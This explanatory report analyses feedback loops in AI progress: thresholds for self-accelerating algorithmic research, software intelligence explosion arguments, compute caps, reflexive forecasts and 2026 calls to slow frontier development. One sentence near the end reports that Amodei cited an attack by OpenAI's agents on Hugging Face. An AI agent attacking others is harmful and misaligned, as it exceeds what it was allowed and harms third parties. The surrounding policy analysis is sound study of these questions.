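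Synthetic data works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Reinforcement learning environments rely on the same kind of checking. Both synthetic data and these environments are poor substitutes for medical research or news, because no program can check a claim about the world that nobody has investigated.

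Cunningham and colleagues say that filtering web text seems to give a one-time gain, while developers may be able to keep expanding the data used in later training. They add that researchers are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments and that AI systems could help design them. If so, money, expert time and compute will limit this kind of data more than the size of the web will.

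Made-to-order data meets one condition for a lever, since a developer can buy more of it. We don't know whether it meets the other, because no published estimate gives how much capability improves when spending on it rises by one percent. Governments have less influence over this data than over web text, because copyright holders and websites have little claim on an exercise that a developer commissions and owns. A government could still limit the supply indirectly by capping total compute, because AI models write and check much of this data on chips that the cap would cover.

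## How AI capabilities feed back into investment, research and policy

A developer has already signed contracts for most of the compute it will use over the next twelve months, so a forecaster can treat that compute as exogenous and enter it as a given number with little loss of accuracy. This works badly over five years, because the compute the company can buy in 2031 depends on what it earns and raises before then, which depends on how capable its models become. In a five-year forecast, compute is therefore endogenous, and capability is an input as well as an outcome.

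AI capabilities affect later AI progress partly through investment. AI systems also do some of the research used to develop their successors, and governments and companies respond to AI's capabilities by trying to speed up or slow down its development.

### Loops as products of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is an input to the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raised capability by 2 percent, and 1 percent more capability raised the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.3 percent, the loop's strength would be 0.6.

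Their simplest graph contains one loop, in which today's algorithms affect how easily researchers find better ones. In Jones's research equation, this loop has a strength of 1 − β, which is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. The baseline model adds what they call the core feedback loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to improve algorithms. The strengths of the two loops add up, and progress accelerates on its own if

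(1 − β) + λ × u × s > 1

Here s is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises one percent, u is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises one percent, and λ is again the response of discoveries to research effort. If the total is above one, efficiency grows faster the higher it gets, even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If the total is exactly one, efficiency grows at a steady rate, and if it is below one, efficiency growth fades unless some outside input keeps rising.

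The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. He left out the possibility that ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. In that case, progress could fade even if AI took over every research task.

The total can also rise above one and fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. The loop would then stall until AI could improve the other process.

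A feedback loop can also be strong but limited to one area. AI might become very good at optimising training code, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at most paid work. Algorithms would then improve ever faster while revenue and economic output hardly grew.

### The 15 percent threshold

The condition can be rearranged as

(λ/β) × u × s > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is the log growth of efficiency divided by the log growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year.

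They estimate s by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, treating one point as one step on a log scale. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that an efficiency gain has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, which makes s 6.5.

They have almost no evidence for the remaining variable, u, which is the rise in research effort from one more index point. So they calculate how large it would have to be to cross the threshold, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would be over the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

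Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which gives a rough estimate of 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

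At 9 percent, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, well below one. But changing the first number alone could reverse the conclusion. The table keeps s at 6.5 and recalculates the threshold for other growth rates, including Epoch AI's estimate of 6x a year for algorithmic progress and Anson Ho's guess of 10x.

| Efficiency, per year | Research effort, per year | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
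|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5x | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 3x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |

With efficiency growth of 6x, the threshold is almost exactly the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and with 10x, AI progress would already be past the threshold. But the higher estimates of efficiency growth cover more recent years, when research effort may also have grown faster than 3x because developers gave AI agents so much more compute.

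The 9 percent figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. That gain also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't exactly correspond to the 16 points. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs chips as well as people, so doubling each engineer's output doesn't double research effort.

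Another way to estimate u gives a similar impression. If AI labour is an ordinary input to research, u equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by the value of better models relative to more copies of them. Older estimates of that relative value range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running AI systems would have to take up about half of all research spending for u to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues think the share spent on running AI systems is still low.

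However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent jump. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have raised productivity by more than 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The value of 6.5 is based on the most data, but it depends on the assumption that efficiency and compute are interchangeable. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, s is lower when compute is fixed, and the threshold is higher.

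In a METR research note, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems fair, since the calculation helps identify what developers should measure but doesn't reliably show which side of the threshold they are on.

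### Revenue, chips and data

The calibration holds compute fixed. In the version where output pays for chips and data, both raise capability again. Output can mean the income of a whole economy or the budget of a single developer.

Cunningham and colleagues add two terms to the core loop. One covers money that buys training compute and data, and the other covers money that buys compute for research. The first of these is

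(rise in output from 1% more capability) × (rise in capability from 1% more training compute + rise in capability from 1% more data)

This loop can sustain an acceleration even if AI does no research. If the response of capability to training compute is again 6.5, and we ignore data, the term exceeds one when each index point raises output by more than 15 percent, assuming the stock of compute eventually grows in proportion to output.

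For a single developer, a 15 percent larger budget per index point is plausible, since AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year. But we can't tell how much of that growth comes from better models and how much from new customers discovering old ones. The whole economy is currently nowhere near growing 15 percent per point. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A developer can grow much faster than the economy for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not forever.

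Two factors weaken the link between AI capability and developers' budgets. First, developers capture only part of the value they create. One study estimates that the value users get from chatbots, beyond what they pay, substantially exceeds the companies' revenue. Second, investors fund developers based on expected results, so a disappointing model could reduce a developer's compute before it reduced revenue.

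*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors, in which research in one sector can make research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Testing this condition requires only three kinds of data: labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector.

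*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists on their research, reports that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in computer hardware than elsewhere. A government that wanted to weaken the feedback loop would therefore achieve more by limiting automated chip research than by limiting AI in ordinary business.

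The 13 percent figure is low partly because, in the model, plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, so the tasks that only people can do never hold back total output. With such bottlenecks, adding more AI workers would help less and less, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output in the model. In a simulation without bottlenecks, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. That result is not a predicted date, because it depends on the absence of bottlenecks, the assumption they doubt most.

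### What feedback does to a lever

Below the threshold, feedback makes a push on compute stronger. Suppose a subsidy doubles a developer's training compute once and for all. The larger training run adds about 4.5 index points. At 9 percent a point, research effort rises by almost half, and algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by the same proportion. That makes the next models more capable again, which adds a smaller amount of research effort, and so on. If the loop has strength k, the total effect on a log scale is the direct effect multiplied by

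1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

| Strength of the loop | Effective compute after training compute doubles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2x |
| 0.3 | 2.7x |
| 0.56 | 4.8x |
| 0.8 | 32x |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The same multiplier applies to a cut. With a loop strength of 0.56, a cap that halved training compute would eventually reduce effective compute to about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. The full effect would take years because each round requires new research and a new training run. An official who looked only at the first year would underestimate the effects of both the subsidy and the cap.

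Above the threshold, freezing compute no longer makes progress fade, because better software supplies the growth that chips used to supply. A cap on compute can still delay any given level of capability, but it can't prevent it. So if the loop is getting stronger, a cap has its largest effect shortly before the loop crosses the threshold.

This assumes that the cap doesn't change the loop's strength. If AI researchers need ever more chips for experiments, the cap would reduce that strength and could bring it back below one.

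### Software progress on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI progress could keep accelerating without any new hardware. They start from a future AI system that can do everything a remote AI researcher can. Soon after building it, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers would improve AI software, which would let the same chips run more of them, or more capable ones, and these would improve the software further.

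Whether this feedback accelerates depends on the return to software research, as in the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Eth and Davidson estimate this return by comparing the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of a given quality halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research workforce has grown, which would put the return above one.

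A return slightly above one would still leave a lot of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.5, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes eight months. With a return of 1.2, the tenth doubling takes a little over half as long as the first, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about ten years. With a return of 2, it becomes infinite after a little over two years.

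Eth and Davidson expect two obstacles to slow AI progress. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They see ways around both, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. If they are right, rules based on compute would soon no longer reflect what the leading systems can do. Governments would instead have to monitor developers' research and the systems they use internally.

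In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. A fully effective cap on compute would block the two hardware loops but leave the software loop's chance unchanged.

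The main weakness in the argument for the software loop is that it measures research effort by counting only researchers. Experimental compute grew at the same time, and if it produced some of the progress, dividing all of the progress by growth in researchers overstates the return. When Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute in research effort, they get a return of about 1. The price evidence from Whitfill and Wu doesn't show how well researchers can substitute for chips, because it is consistent with both easy substitution and almost none.

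Adding researchers may also not make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that let a developer run more AI workers on the same chips from gains that let AI do more kinds of research. The standard model treats the two alike and implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper describes this implication as implausible.

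Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that doubling the number of researchers, even able ones, will speed progress by a smaller proportion once automation has multiplied the workforce many times over, because people can divide a research problem into only so many useful parts. Most growth models assume that each doubling speeds progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. The article still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion.

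One small experiment supports the sceptics. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model, and compared their cost with that of human contributors, who need roughly $2,500 of labour per 1% speedup. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on a heavily optimised program, so they may not apply to research in general.

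*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies the length of a development cycle as another limit. It also finds that when developers share improvements, the whole field can amplify its own progress even if no single developer could do so alone. A rule that kept one company below the threshold for self-amplifying progress might therefore fail to keep the field below it while rivals kept publishing. Secrecy between companies would weaken this feedback.

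A cap on total compute would probably remain largely effective for now, because AI still can't do all the research and the best-documented gains in algorithms depended on scale. A cap on final training runs alone would be easier to undermine, because developers could still use compute to run AI researchers. Both judgements are uncertain, so a government would need to check how much research AI is doing before relying on them.

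### Forecasts as causes

Investors and officials act on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. They call this reflexivity.

Moore's law is an example of a trend that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry went on to build its technology roadmaps around this observation, and suppliers, manufacturers and governments planned their research to match. Moore said in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to the predicted rate.

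No single company could set the pace of Moore's law, but the industry's shared expectation helped keep it going. Projections of AI compute may work similarly. If chipmakers, power companies and investors all plan for computing capacity to triple each year, their plans make the tripling more likely. Past growth then partly reflects how firmly people believed in the trend, and a forecaster who extends it is also assuming that this belief will last.

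Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every 10 points in a published forecast prompt enough regulation to lower that chance by 5 points. Publishing a forecast of 60 percent would then lower the chance to 30 percent. Only a forecast of 40 percent would remain correct after publication, since 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. In practice, this figure can't be calculated because nobody knows how strongly governments respond to forecasts.

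Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI developers often know each other and share incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Ten forecasts that agree may then provide little more information than one, but investors could easily treat them as ten independent forecasts.

### The 2026 calls to pace development

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Davidson and his three co-authors were among the first to sign. The statement responded to a projection and, by their account, urged economists and policymakers to study the economics of transformative AI and build institutions that could steer it.

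In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also expected rapid progress. In May, he estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

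*Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that Amodei cited early signs of self-improving AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, followed by coordination among developers in democratic countries and, eventually, an international arrangement that includes China.

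A developer can adopt the first step alone, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. But evaluators only observe the pace of development. The second step could change that pace, though it requires rivals to agree. Amodei wanted an antitrust exemption so that they could agree legally, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for one before starting on safety measures. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace.

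Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each developer can judge its own risks. That works for flaws in a single product, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern that competition pushes every company to move faster than it would choose to.

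Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump's answer also rests on a forecast of very powerful AI. The same projection can lead a developer to slow down and a government to speed up, so a modeller can't assume even the direction of the policy response.

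Another critic, David Sacks, doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change its course, but objected to letting the leading company set the speed. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Its executives were therefore issuing forecasts that would draw money into AI while calling for slower progress. That doesn't show the call was insincere, but investors could act on the forecasts much more easily than rival companies could act on the call to slow down.

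There is no sign that developers ordered fewer chips because of these appeals. Local opposition has had a more visible effect on construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is about a ninth of what OpenAI alone plans to spend on computing power through 2030, and companies may have moved some of the cancelled projects to places that wanted them.
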